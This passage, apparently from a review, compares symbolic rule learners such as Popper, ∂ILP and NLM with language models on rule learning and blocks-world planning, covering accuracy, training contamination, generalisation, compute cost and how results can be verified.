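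Language models can translate a problem into formal notation for a classical planner instead of writing the plan themselves. Jiang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash do this from English descriptions, and its translation accuracy stayed at 100 per cent up to 100 blocks. The planner ran out of time on large problems, so they counted a translation as a success if it matched the correct one, whether or not the planner found a plan.

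### Learning rules from examples

The closest comparison with ILP gives a language model the same input as a symbolic learner. Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026), in *ALBI*, kept Popper's cycle of proposing, testing and learning from failure, but had a language model propose the programs. In each round, the model writes three candidates, Prolog tests them on the examples, and the model receives a report on the mistakes. They used 30 of Popper's standard tasks, including list programs and the rules of simple games:

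| Proposer | Tasks solved | Average rounds | Rounds with renamed predicates | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popper's solver | 30 | 6.8 | – | 82 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 334 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 398 seconds |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1,632 seconds |

One task took Popper 1,186 seconds, and without it Popper's average would be about 44 seconds. Popper also received limits on the number of rules, conditions and variables, which the language models did not. Renaming every predicate to p1, p2 and so on made the models slower, but they still solved every task they had solved with the original names.

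Renaming does not rule out that the models were trained on similar tasks. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised the blocks world from its structure even when every name was a random string.

The perfect scores also measure only whether a program fits the examples it came from. Benterki and colleagues report no test on larger problems. One of their tasks, which has no negative examples, is to work out which variables in a computer program may point to which places in memory. Gemini wrote the standard four rules from textbooks, while Popper found rules that fitted coincidences in the data and would fail on larger programs. When GPT-5.4 Pro tried to shorten its own correct rules, it made one of them wrong, but the program still fitted the examples. Background knowledge from training can therefore lead a model to the right rule, but the examples can't confirm that the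 rule is right. Some of ∂ILP's grandparent programs also fitted their examples but failed to generalise.

Small language models are worse at writing rules. In *CRAFT* (2026), a study of rule learning for robots, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote rules that were mostly too narrow and did worse than the paper's own method.

### Comparing them on equal terms

The number of labelled examples is a poor measure of how much prior knowledge each system has, because the systems get that knowledge in different forms.

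| System | Examples for a task | What a person supplies | What limits larger problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∂ILP | 11 for even numbers | Facts and a template | Memory, which grows with the number of objects |
| NLM | 50,000 to 200,000 for family trees and graphs | Facts, breadth and depth | Memory and a fixed number of layers |
| Popper | 200 in Zhang and colleagues' tests | Predicates and limits on the rules | The length of the program to find |
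| Language model, reasoning in text | One or two solved planning problems | The legal moves | Errors and the length of the reasoning |
| Language model, writing a program | None, if it knows the legal moves | The legal moves, or predicates and examples | The program's running time |

A language model needs few new examples partly because it has already seen many in its training text, which probably includes the blocks world and its standard solution.

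The computation needed for each new problem differs even more. Popper averaged one second per learning task over 29,045 tasks in *CRAFT*, and a learned program then runs without Popper. GPT-5.2 took about 102 seconds for each of its 48 blocks-world problems. Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 *tokens*, or word fragments, for each step of the shortest plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. At 47 tokens per step, a model with that limit would run out after about 1,400 steps, even if it made no mistakes. Some of Corrêa and colleagues' problems need plans of more than 1,000 steps.

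Someone who uses a language model for planning can quickly check each plan by simulating its moves. Mistakes are then harmless if the model can try again, but it may still be unable to solve the next problem. A program allows a stronger check, because someone can prove, by hand or in Lean, that it is correct for problems of every size. ∂ILP, Popper and a language model that writes code can all produce such a program, but the NLM cannot.
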